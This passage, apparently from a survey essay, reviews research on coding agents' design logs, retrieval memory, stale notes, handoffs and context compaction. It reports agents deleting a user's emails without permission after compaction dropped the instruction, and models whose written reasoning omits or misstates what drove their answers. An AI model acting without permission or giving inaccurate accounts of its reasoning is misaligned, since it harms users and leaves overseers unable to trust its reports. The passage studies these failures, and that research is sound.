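The most useful result for log design concerns the "supersedes" field. For three months, the tool's technical interface described the field correctly, but the instructions that agents read at the start of a session didn't mention it. Agents used it in only 9 of the 390 decisions from that period, 8 of them from one project within six hours. A user complained that summaries were filling up with contradictory decisions. After Malo and Qiu added the field to the instructions, agents used it in 4 of the next 119 decisions. Malo and Qiu don't know how many decisions reversed an earlier one, so these figures can't show how often agents forgot to use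 the field. In two scripted trials with the new instructions, the agents used it without a reminder.

As the log grows, reading it also takes more tokens. In one project with 101 standing decisions, the summary reached about 30,000 tokens, probably more than the retry module's own code. Writing the log had become easy, but the agent had to read the summary in every new session.

### Choices that nobody noticed making

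An agent can log a decision only if it recognises that it made one. Suppose somebody asks for a function that retries failed orders, without saying when it should stop. The agent has to choose a limit, perhaps five attempts, and a later reader may assume there was a reason for that number.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls such a choice an implicit assumption and defines it by three conditions: the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one other choice would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. In one example, the request is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code with two behaviors the request didn't specify. The code returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and it returns an empty list if there is no answer.

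AssumptionMiner gives a language model the request and the finished code, and asks it to list every design decision that the request didn't require, each with a realistic alternative. It then links each decision to the lines of code that depend on it. If the developer changes a decision, the software rewrites only those lines.

Wu tested this on 180 deliberately vague programming tasks with 676 known assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.816 out of 1. When a match also had to name the same design decision as the reference, the best score fell to 0.66. The tool therefore misses some decisions or reports wrong ones. It would also produce a lot of material, since at nearly four assumptions per task, a module with 300 similar functions would have more than a thousand.

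This list gives alternatives that the model could have chosen but nobody tried, and it doesn't explain why the model made its choice. It can still help an owner by showing that a number may be arbitrary. If a log entry reads "five attempts, not specified in the request", a successor can change the five without searching for a reason that may not exist.

### Who judges the reasons?

The focus group was happy to let AI draft the records, but strongly agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, answer for the results and write the rules that agents must follow. One participant's organisation kept such rules in a document that only humans could edit. The participants thought that AI doesn't know a team's skills, its strategic goals or the constraints on the company. An agent could read some of this if someone wrote it down, so part of the objection is about missing records rather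 than judgment.

This division of labour works only if people think about what they approve. Van Heesch and his co-authors warn of "fly-by approval", in which people who are often asked to confirm things agree automatically, as they do with cookie banners. A record can then carry a person's name even though only the agent considered the reason. The session lasted 90 minutes and drew on a single conference, and most questionnaire respondents were academics. It is therefore evidence of what some thoughtful people believe, but not of how well the arrangement works.

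### Is the recorded reason the real one?

A more serious problem with letting an agent record its own reasons is that its explanation may not describe what drove its choice. Brandes points out that no check on the record alone can detect this, because a false record can have the same form as a true one. If someone writes the record after the event, readers can't tell an accurate account from a rationalisation.

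Two Anthropic studies show that a language model's account of its reasoning can omit or misstate how it reached an answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

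These are old models and small tasks, and neither study looked at design records. Newer models may report their reasons more accurately, or they may just give more convincing explanations. People don't always describe their own thinking accurately either. One of the design students Fischer's group filmed insisted that he couldn't think in terms of issues and arguments while designing. The recording showed that he did, which greatly surprised him.

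The addition example also suggests why an inaccurate account can be useful. Carrying the one is a sound way to show that 95 is correct, even though the model didn't get 95 that way. A successor usually needs a sound justification more than a history of the earlier instance's computation, and a justification is all that design space analysis was meant to provide. Suppose an agent picked 30 seconds because that number is common in other people's code, then wrote that the supplier allows two requests a minute. The record gives the wrong reason for the agent's choice, but as long as the limit is real, the next owner can still use it to decide when to change the wait.

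Statements about events are different because a successor can look for evidence outside the record, as Brandes recommends. "We tried parallel retries and cancellations arrived first" is useful only if it happened; otherwise, it will turn people away from a design that might have worked. The harness, not the model, records the commands the agent ran and their output in the trajectory. If the team keeps the trajectory, a link from the log to the failed run would let the next instance check the claim.

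Omissions are harder to catch, and most of the models' failures in the hint experiment were omissions. Suppose the agent kept retries sequential because it had seen the ordering fault, but recorded only the supplier's limit. The record is true, but when the supplier raises the limit, the agent's successor will see no reason left to avoid parallel retries. A team could look for such gaps with the hint experiment's method, by giving a copy of the agent the same task and context but a much higher limit. If the copy still keeps retries sequential, the record is probably missing a reason.

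## Does retrieving past work help the agent or mislead it?

A design log soon grows too long to read before every change. A retrieval memory stores the log outside the context window, searches it for passages related to the task and adds only the best matches to the context. The log can then be any length, but the agent sees only what the search returns.

### How a retrieval memory works

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemDev-Bench*, follow one small job through five such systems. An agent had to add an option to a function in xarray, a data-processing library, so that users could choose whether an array kept its metadata, such as units. The agent's first change broke the existing behaviour, and metadata disappeared whenever the option was left unset. A test failed, the agent corrected the default, and the tests passed. A later agent with a related problem could use this history, which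 reaches it in three steps:

- **Storing.** A language model turns the session into short notes. With A-Mem, the working agent writes them itself. With Claude-Mem, a second model writes observations after each tool call. Supermemory also keeps the conversation the notes came from.
- **Indexing.** An embedding model converts each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
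- **Selecting.** The same model converts the agent's question into numbers, and the system returns the notes with the closest lists, often about five. Mem0 also matches keywords and names.

Retrieval easily finds the note about the default for the question "How should where preserve attributes?", because both are about the same thing. An owner often needs a note about something other than the topic of the request. If somebody asks to split the failed orders between two servers, the most useful note is the one about cancellations overtaking their orders, which doesn't mention servers. An embedding model can match "resend" with "retry", but this note is connected to the request by cause and effect, so a note about configuring servers will probably rank higher. A-Mem can link related notes when it stores them and follow the links later, but this helps only if the model identified the connection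 when it stored them.

The memory system may also never have saved the note. Mem0's instructions for extracting notes exclude passing exploration and proposals that nobody accepted. This reduces clutter, but it could also exclude an attempt at parallel retries that an agent dropped after an hour.

### What did MemDev-Bench test?

Chen and colleagues paired 555 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with 4,869 earlier tasks from the same 22 repositories, removing any earlier tasks that gave away the solution. A language model labelled how much each earlier task would help, and three senior engineers checked the labels and kept 88% of them. A strongly related task gives direct help, for example because it has the same root cause or sets a design rule that the new change must respect. A weakly related task gives useful background. An unrelated task gives no real help,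 even if it touches the same file. About 40% of the earlier tasks in the Verified part and 30% in the Pro part were related.

To limit the cost, they ran their experiments only on Verified tasks, using Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent worked through the earlier tasks in order while the memory system recorded notes, then attempted the target task three times without adding to them. They tested three kinds of history: 3 to 10 related tasks, the same tasks mixed with unrelated ones (7 to 21 in all), and a longer stretch of the repository's development (13 to 35 tasks).

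The researchers also stopped the agent from looking up answers. With open web access and no memory, it had solved 93% of the tasks, often by finding the published fix, compared with 73% under the restrictions. But the restrictions also blocked the repository's own history, which a working agent could normally search. The agent therefore had fewer alternatives to the memory systems than it would have in practice.

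The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The "hard" tasks are the 133 that the agent usually failed without memory, and the "easy" ones are 50 of the tasks it usually solved.

| What the agent received | Hard, related history | Hard, unrelated tasks added | Hard, longer history | Easy, related history | Easy, unrelated tasks added | Easy, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
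| No memory | 35.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Full trajectories | 39.1 | 37.3 | 39.6 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 90.0 |
| A-Mem | 40.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| Mem0 | 40.1 | 38.1 | 41.1 | 96.7 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| MemOS | 36.8 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| Supermemory | 40.6 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.3 |
| Claude-Mem | 41.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

Most of the systems added three to seven points on hard tasks, while MemOS added very little. On easy tasks, the five systems averaged 94.9% with related history and slightly less than the no-memory rate with the other two kinds of history. With only 50 easy tasks, a half-point difference is too small to show that memory hurt performance overall.

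An average can hide tasks that memory rescued and others that it spoiled. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each of the three runs without memory with each of the three runs with it, which gives nine pairs per task. A rescue is a pair in which only the run with memory succeeded, and a harm is a pair in which only the run without it did. Rescues minus harms equals the change in the success rate. These are the averages for the five systems, as percentages of all pairs:

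| | Related history | Unrelated tasks added | Longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks, rescued | 11.7 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| Hard tasks, harmed | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Easy tasks, rescued | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Easy tasks, harmed | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that unrelated history tends to increase harm. The evidence is modest, since on hard tasks the longest history did no more harm than related history alone. Some of the rescues and harms are also due to chance. If the researchers compared two sets of runs without memory, an agent that solves a task half the time would still produce both.

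### How does a memory mislead?

To find harm that was not chance, Chen and colleagues read the failed attempts on 76 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. In 115 of these failures, the memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. They found four patterns, which sometimes overlapped:

- The agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or stage. This was the most common mistake with every kind of history, and agents repeatedly made it after finding the right file.
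- It adopted a note whose assumptions didn't fit the new task. This was most frequent when the history contained only related tasks.
- It extended an old solution further than the task needed.
- It kept following a note after the code or the tests had contradicted it.

In each pattern, the agent treated the note as a solution without checking whether it applied. A better search wouldn't prevent this, because a note can be closely related to the task and still be wrong for it.

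The benefits were mostly in the details of editing. On 68 tasks that the agent had failed every time without memory, it already changed about 74% of the right files, and memory rarely improved on that. Memory more often led it to the right lines within a file. The share of tests for the requested behaviour that passed rose from 18% to between 23% and 29%. (Some of this rise would probably have occurred without memory too, because the researchers had picked tasks on which the agent had just done badly.)

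Chen and colleagues also ran 29 other memory systems once each on 150 of the tasks. The systems solved between 46.0% and 52.7% of these tasks, compared with 47.8% without memory. A baseline that uses a database's ordinary text search solved 50.0%, more than 14 of the other systems did. With one run each, the exact ranking means little, but the more elaborate systems had no obvious advantage.

### Why do full trajectories save steps?

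The agent can receive the complete trajectories of the earlier tasks instead of notes. On hard tasks, this reduced the average number of steps from 185 to 142 with related history and to 113 with the longer history. Across all tasks and histories, the agent took about 34% fewer steps and wrote 28% fewer tokens than without memory.

Input rose from about 6 million tokens per hard task to 16 million with related history and 33 million with the longer history, because the harness resent the old trajectories at every step. Prompts with the longer history averaged about 290,000 tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's cached price of $0.20 per million tokens, the additional input would cost a little over $5 per task.

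The notes from the five memory systems saved the agent hardly any steps. They can leave out the order in which the agent inspected the code, its failed attempts, its revisions and the intermediate test results. An agent that reads only "resolve the default this way" has to look up the surrounding code again. An agent given full trajectories made roughly six to eight fewer searches and five to nine fewer file reads per task than in the other conditions. About half of the saved steps came between its first and last edits.

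This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it by removing the failed attempts from the trajectories and running the agent again. An agent that takes fewer steps may also skip necessary checks. On easy tasks, the share of pairs harmed by full trajectories rose from 0.7% with related history to 4.2% when unrelated tasks were added and 6.7% with the longer history.

### Where does useful experience get lost?

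*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests memory systems on tasks for which the history is known to contain something useful, so a lack of useful history can't explain a system's failure to help. Its 111 tasks come from 90 repositories, with 3,634 trajectories of earlier work. The researchers kept a task only if a lesson from an earlier task had raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on it. Each lesson states the kind of bug, the root cause, the pattern of the fix and what to remember.

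They then gave the same lessons to five other models. Success rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points on four of them and didn't change on the fifth, but none of the gains was statistically distinguishable from zero. All five models took fewer steps, but so did the three that received an irrelevant passage about dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. With that passage, GLM-5's average fell from 77 steps to 69, and it solved slightly fewer tasks. A shorter run is therefore weak evidence that a memory was useful.

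Four memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) were each tested with three of the models and had to find useful material in the same history themselves. Eleven of the 12 combinations scored between 0.2 and 5.5 points lower than the model without memory. The exception was MemoryOS with GLM-5, which gained 2.0 points.

The researchers examined 231 cases from two of the models in which a memory system had lowered the number of successes:

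| What went wrong first | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The relevant earlier task never entered the memory | 16.0% |
| The search returned an unrelated entry | 1.3% |
| Related material arrived, but the fix was missing or buried | 69.3% |
| The entry was good, but the agent still failed | 13.4% |

Two language models relabelled the cases. Their labels often differed on whether an entry was unrelated or merely badly written, but in both sets, most failures were still attributed to the entry itself. In one case from aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, the verified lesson took five lines. A-MEM supplied 334 lines about another issue, and a model that had solved the task in all four runs without memory failed in all four runs with that entry. Length was a large part of the problem, since cutting random lines from such entries recovered nearly as many successes as cutting the lines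 that looked like misplaced instructions.

That seems to clash with the good results for full trajectories in MemDev-Bench. The reason may be that a full trajectory runs from the first inspection to the final test, while a retrieved piece can end before the fix. The low share of search failures also shouldn't reassure an owner too much, because the researchers had shortlisted earlier tasks that shared files, folders or names with the new one, which makes them easy to find. The request to split orders between two servers shares none of these with the old ordering fault.

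*VibeMemBench* recommends adding memories only where the model is likely to fail without them, because all the systems gained successes on tasks with room for improvement and lost some on tasks the model had always solved. Part of that pattern is chance, since a model that succeeded four times out of four can only match or lower its score. The irrelevant passage led to the same pattern, with 23 successes gained and 44 lost across three models. The verified lessons led to 82 gained and 51 lost, so they helped much more than the passage and did only slightly more harm.

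The recommendation to supply memories only when the system expects failure is also risky for an agent that owns a module. A capable model will probably write parallel retries that pass every test, so the system would not expect failure and would withhold the warning about cancellations.

### What if the code can't supply the fact?

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) uses tasks that depend on information from an earlier session that an agent couldn't infer from the code. In a typical task, a reviewer says that future exports from a module must carry a particular private marker. Neither the later request nor the files contain the marker, but a hidden test passes only if the agent reproduces it exactly. Other tasks involve a fact about the architecture that a migration has since changed, or a reviewer's preference that applies to only one module.

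Without memory, the agent passed 21 of 180 attempts. It passed 82 with a word-for-word record of earlier events, 83 with Singh's system, which adds organised notes to that record, and 97 with Mem0 set to store text word for word. Each was significantly better than no memory, but the experiment doesn't establish which is best. Mem0's default setting, which rewrites text into extracted facts, failed a check before the test, so Singh didn't evaluate it.

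| Benchmark | What the later task needs | Success without memory | Success with a memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemDev-Bench, hard tasks | A real change, for which the history may help | 35.3% | 35.3–42.6% |
| VibeMemBench, three models | A real change, for which one old lesson has helped before | 55.0–69.8% | 49.5–69.6% |
| DreamBench-SWE | A fact that only an earlier session contains | 11.7% | 45.6–53.9% |

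The results are compatible if memory matters most when the code lacks the information the agent needs. An old lesson adds little to most ordinary repairs, and can distract the agent, because a capable model can work them out for itself. Memory is more useful for facts the model can't infer, such as a reviewer's private marker or the rate limit of a supplier it has never dealt with. An owner needs many such facts. But Singh wrote the tasks to depend on them, so the large gain doesn't show how often they matter in ordinary maintenance. Even with memory, the agent failed about half the time.

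### When a memory used to be true

Suppose the retry module's memory contains this entry: "The supplier accepts two requests a minute, so never retry sooner than 30 seconds." The supplier then raises its limit to ten requests a minute. The code still runs, and the entry still matches any question about retries. An instance asked to clear a backlog before a sale finds the entry and refuses to shorten the wait, although six seconds would now be enough. If the supplier had instead lowered the limit to one request a minute, following the entry would lead to rejected orders.

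Saving the new terms may not be enough. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) points out that similarity search doesn't account for when a note was written. After somebody renames a function, the notes with its old and new names are about equally close to a question about it, so the search returns both and the model can't determine which is current. Ding and colleagues add that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence simply because it matches the search more strongly.

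Even when an entry links to its source, agents often don't follow the link. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line notes about a business. One note prohibited a type of discount because it had once driven customers away, but a newer record had withdrawn that finding. Before deciding what to do, the model could look up the sources of two notes.

Nakayashiki tested six recent Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5, with a note containing a prohibition that no longer applied. The models looked up the prohibition's source in only about one run in five, and about three-quarters of decisions followed the prohibition. When Nakayashiki removed it from the note, the models looked up the same source in about 70% of runs. Models apparently check a note less often when it appears to settle the question.

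The models usually followed the newer record once they saw it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups to show it to them, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a further experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that limit an option under consideration worked about as well. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note made no clear difference. The experiments used invented business decisions with six notes, and Nakayashiki doesn't estimate how often real memories go out of date. But the instruction would suit a module owner, who could check every note that says "never" before obeying it.

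### Changes that nobody announces

In Nakayashiki's test, the newer record explicitly withdrew the old one, but often no record does this. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one invalid without mentioning it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg, so an assistant shouldn't suggest a cycling route.

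Some conflicts concern a single fact, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the leg and the cycling. This indirect kind is harder, and it would arise for the retry module if a session mentioned that the shop had changed suppliers. The old rate limit would no longer apply, even though nobody had discussed it.

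Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. These are their equivalents for the retry module:

- Does the two-requests limit still apply? This asks directly whether the old fact holds.
- "Since the supplier allows two requests a minute, how long will 100 orders take?" The model should reject the outdated premise.
- "How quickly can we clear the backlog?" The model should use the current facts without any hint that something has changed.

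The best model answered only 55.2% correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it. The scenarios are everyday conversations that language models wrote and experts reviewed. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4, have since been replaced, and they couldn't run a test, as an agent working on code can. Still, the contrast with Nakayashiki's results suggests that an agent handles a change much better when somebody has written "this replaces the old limit" than when it has to infer the change.

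### Checking whether a memory still applies

A memory system can explicitly mark that a new fact replaces an old one. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* uses a fixed rule that a new value replaces the old one. Supermemory marks a corrected fact as current and keeps the earlier version as history. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that revises stored notes when new information arrives and searches for other notes the change affects. All of these systems depend on somebody recording the new fact.

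If a memory describes the code, the system can instead tie it to a commit. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) proposes an index that the system can rebuild from the repository at any commit, so comparing versions shows what has changed. Only sessions whose code passed review and was merged into the main branch can add to the shared memory. This rule keeps out unverified claims, but it would also exclude the abandoned attempt at parallel retries.

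Tying a memory to a whole file produces many false alarms, because most edits leave most of the file's behaviour unchanged. In a case from *MemTrace* (2026), one change to a test file invalidated 15 pieces of stored evidence. *EA-Graph* (2026) therefore ties each claim to the content an agent used to verify it. After a change, the claim is unaffected, affected or unprovable. It is unprovable if something it depends on has changed but the agent can't see the new content. The owner can then ask the supplier instead of guessing.

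Comparing commits will not reveal that the supplier has changed its terms. *Many Steps into One* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which stored programs stop working after an unannounced change to the software they call. The paper's only protection against such changes is a statistical monitor that adds up signs of trouble until they pass a threshold. A monitor on the retry module could detect a lower limit, because more orders would fail, but it would miss a higher one, because every order would still go through and the shop would keep waiting longer than necessary.

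The agent therefore has to check the limit when a task depends on it. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating a retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the live environment, and trusting it less the longer it has gone unverified. The entry for the supplier's limit could include the address of the current terms and the date of the last check. An instance asked to make retries faster would look up the terms, find the new limit of ten requests a minute, shorten the wait to six seconds and correct the entry.

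The warning about parallel retries needs its own entry, or a system that retires the old rate limit may remove the warning too. It also needs a different check, in which the agent sends an order and its cancellation at nearly the same time to see whether the cancellation can still arrive first.

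## What is lost when one instance hands over unfinished work?

When a session ends halfway through a task, the next instance inherits unfinished changes as well as memories of finished tasks, and has to work out which changes to keep. Suppose the supplier has raised its limit to ten requests a minute, and somebody asks an agent to speed up the retry module. The agent builds parallel retries, sees a cancellation arrive before the order it cancels, deletes the parallel code and shortens the wait from 30 seconds to six. Its session ends before it has run the tests. The next instance finds a six-second wait where the last committed version has 30 seconds, and nothing in the files explains the change or mentions the parallel version.

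### Interrupting an agent partway through

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work such a successor has to repeat. They had an agent using the open model Qwen3.6-27B start 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They froze the repository at up to three points in each run: after the agent's first change to the source code, after its first result from a test or similar check, and after its first change following a failed check. Only 31 runs reached the third point, so there were 181 interruptions.

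At each one, a new agent received the original task, the frozen repository and one of four handoffs:

- nothing more, so that it had only the files
- the raw trace, which is the first agent's trajectory up to that point
- summary notes, a free-form account that the first agent's model wrote from this record
- structured notes with fixed fields, some of which software filled in from the logs (such as the changed files and the last test command), while the model filled in others (such as what remained uncertain)

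The successors used three models, for a total of 2,172 runs. A run counted as solved if the final code passed the benchmark's official tests. KC and Budathoki measured effort by the number of events (model actions and tool outputs) and by the number of prompt tokens, summed over all prompts in a run.

| Successor | Handoff | Solved | Median events | Median prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Repository only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
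| Qwen | Raw trace | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 million |
| Qwen | Summary notes | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 million |
| Qwen | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 million |
| Gemma | Repository only | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 million |
| Gemma | Raw trace | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 million |
| Gemma | Summary notes | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 million |
| Gemma | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 million |
| Devstral | Repository only | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 million |
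| Devstral | Raw trace | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 million |
| Devstral | Summary notes | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 million |
| Devstral | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 million |

Every kind of history saved effort, cutting median events by 20% to 59% and prompt tokens by 42% to 63%. A Qwen successor with only the files did nearly as much work as the first agent, whose traces had a median of 107 events. Including the raw trace made the successor's first prompt about 12 times as long, but the successor needed so many fewer steps that it used fewer tokens overall.

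The reductions look smaller when each run is compared with the repository-only run from the same interruption. For Gemma with structured notes, the reduction in events could be anywhere from 1% to 18%. These figures also exclude the work of writing the notes.

The gains in solved tasks were smaller and less even. The raw trace raised the success rate significantly for all three models. Notes raised it significantly only for Devstral, and the gains of one to five points for Qwen and Gemma could be due to chance. So for many of these tasks, a successor can recover what it needs from the files, but it takes longer.

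All three were mid-sized open models with 24 to 31 billion weights. A stronger model might need less help to navigate unfamiliar code, or might make better use of the notes. The savings do not seem to depend on which of these models started the work. When KC and Budathoki also used Gemma and Devstral as the first agent, the raw trace reduced median events in all nine pairings.

### The loss is greatest after a failure

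Successors that had only the files needed the most events when they took over after a failed check. The files showed the first agent's latest edit, but not which test had failed or why the agent had responded as it did. From this point, Devstral solved six of 31 tasks with the files alone and 12 with either the raw trace or summary notes. Qwen also improved with every kind of history. Gemma improved only with the raw trace and did slightly worse with summary notes, but a difference of two tasks out of 31 is too small to mean much.

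The successor in the retry module is in the same position, and may well build the parallel version again.

Successors can also damage work that is already correct. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the code would already have passed the official tests, and the successor only had to leave it working. Devstral did so 77.0% of the time when it had only the files, and 93.4% to 98.4% of the time when it also had a trace or notes. The other two models broke finished work less often, but they also did better with some history. This matters to a module owner because most of the code an owner inherits is finished but looks as if it could still be improved.

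History helped less with the 110 tasks that still needed work. When successors had only the files, they completed 13.6% to 23.6% of these tasks, and the best handoff for each model raised the range to 23.6% to 28.2%. Gemma completed one or two fewer tasks with notes than without.

### Should the successor get notes or the full trace?

The raw trace is the safest choice if it fits in the successor's context window. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the successor succeeded only with the raw trace. But the successor has to separate useful evidence from dead ends, and a long project soon produces a trace too long for any context window.

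Notes are short enough to keep, but they sometimes leave out important details. When KC and Budathoki read individual cases, they found notes that were correct in outline but omitted the exact test command or a warning. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, the successor failed with the structured notes, which left it unclear whether the last check had passed, but succeeded with the free-form notes. In another Sphinx task, the successor succeeded only with the structured notes, because they named the bug, the relevant test and the doubtful part of the first agent's fix.

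Successors also sometimes trusted a mistaken interpretation and continued with an unproductive approach, even though every prompt included instructions to treat the handoff as historical evidence and check important claims against the code.

The structured notes have fields suited to the current task, including observed failures, remaining uncertainty and changes that may need undoing. A careful writer would record the overtaken cancellation under observed failures. But the notes, like an ADR, have no field for what would justify reconsidering the decision.

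### Compaction as a handoff to oneself

In compaction, an agent hands unfinished work to itself with only a summary to continue from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 recent models write that summary in *CompAct-Bench*. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three trial runs, and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model then summarized the history in about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from there. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

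These figures probably exaggerate the loss in ordinary use. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so even a small detour could make it fail. The coding histories also averaged only 8,800 tokens, and no working agent would compact so little text so severely. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which tested data-analysis agents, compaction changed little for the more thorough agents and raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark by 6.4 points, but it pushed weaker agents into long, repetitive runs.

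The coding tasks in CompAct-Bench are more useful for what they show about files and summaries. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to continue, all with the same number of steps left:

| Where the run stopped | Starting the task afresh | Partly finished files, no summary | Partly finished files and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
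| Three quarters of the way | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

By the late stage, the files preserved most of the progress, and the summary added another 14 points. The early summary didn't help, perhaps because the agent had mostly been reading code that it could read again. Chen and colleagues conclude that in coding, the summary mainly needs to include what isn't in the repository, such as earlier decisions, rejected alternatives and next steps.

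They also tested web research, where the evidence exists only in the agent's context. The success rate fell from 52.9% after an early interruption to 34.6% after a late one. An owner's reasons are more like this evidence than like code. The longer an agent works without writing them down, the more of them a summary has to preserve.

When a summary left out something critical, agents more often repeated work they had already done. In many other failures, the summary presented a tentative idea as settled. Suppose the retry agent suspected for a while that a slow network had caused the overtaken cancellation. If the summary records this as fact, the agent may decide that parallel retries are safe on a faster network.

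### Instructions that summaries drop

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call side constraints, which are standing instructions about how to carry out a task, such as "show me every change to the retry rules before you deploy it".

In one experiment, an agent had instructions to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, it never deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the instruction. It was missing in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, and also in 47 sessions without deletions, where a user would have had no reason to notice. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

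Wang and colleagues then placed 15 side constraints in contexts of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. Most of the summarizing models were small or open. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material and the prompt. Some of the long contexts were made by joining separate conversations, so it was somewhat reasonable for a model to treat an early instruction as part of a finished topic.

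That excuse doesn't apply to the coding sessions in the study. The sessions had 126 side constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Retention was better in shorter contexts, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens on one set of material. It was usually also better when the instruction came late or the user called it important. Instructions about how to reach a result had the lowest retention.

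As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose that a small language model read each message from the user and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions, and the agent then made the right choice in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice tests.

A list made only from the user's messages works for instructions because users state them in a few messages that are easy to find. It would leave out the ordering fault, which the retry agent learned about from a failed run. An owner still needs something like a design log for facts it discovers itself.

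In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that firm restrictions tend to weaken when agents summarise them for one another.

### Why can't a better summary keep everything?

Better models and prompts can improve a summary, but the agent still has to write it before anyone knows what the next question will be. *KVMem* (2026) argues that this causes a loss because compaction can turn two different histories into the same summary. For example, the retry agent might try parallel retries and see the fault in one session, but never consider them in another. Both summaries could end as "one retry at a time, wait reduced to six seconds". If somebody later asks whether anyone has tried parallel retries, an agent with only that sentence will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

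Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, work out how long a summary must be to avoid this. They use a well-known mathematical problem in which Alice knows the history and Bob receives the question. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing the question, and Bob can't ask her anything.

They prove that the shortest summary that lets a model answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob answer them. The model that writes the summary does Alice's job and the model that reads it does Bob's, so any method that works for one pair works for the other. Mathematicians have already calculated the length of Alice's message for many kinds of question, and those results apply to compaction.

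For example, an agent might summarize which outside packages a repository uses, and somebody might later ask whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security faults. If the agent had seen the list first, it could have recorded the answer in one bit. Otherwise, its summary has to identify every package, because any of them could be on the list.

Recording which N packages were chosen from U possible ones takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. For 200 packages out of about two million, the minimum is roughly 2,700 bits, compared with 4,200 for a plain list. Even a perfect summary could therefore be little more than a third shorter than the list, whichever model wrote it.

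This limit is severe only for questions about exact details. A few lines can explain roughly how the retry module works, which is enough to answer many questions about it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries keep general patterns and discard specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions first. The supplier's limit is one such number, and a cancellation that follows its order within a few seconds is one such edge case.

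Existing systems also do much worse than the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and specified that the summary would only have to show whether a given item was in the set. Answers based on the summary were not much better than random guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for this kind of question, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few owners need to memorise 15,000 items, but the test shows that a summary can fail even when the kind of question is specified in advance.

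The theorem assumes that the agent has only the summary. Many harnesses keep the full transcript on disk, though, and an agent that knows the question can go back to it. Summarising the whole transcript again for each question would be expensive. For an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5, Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that generating the new summary alone would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Searching the transcript for "parallel" is much cheaper, provided the agent suspects there is something to find. The theorem also covers only a single compaction, and according to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), no existing benchmark properly measures the effect of repeated compactions.

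### What gets lost in delegation?

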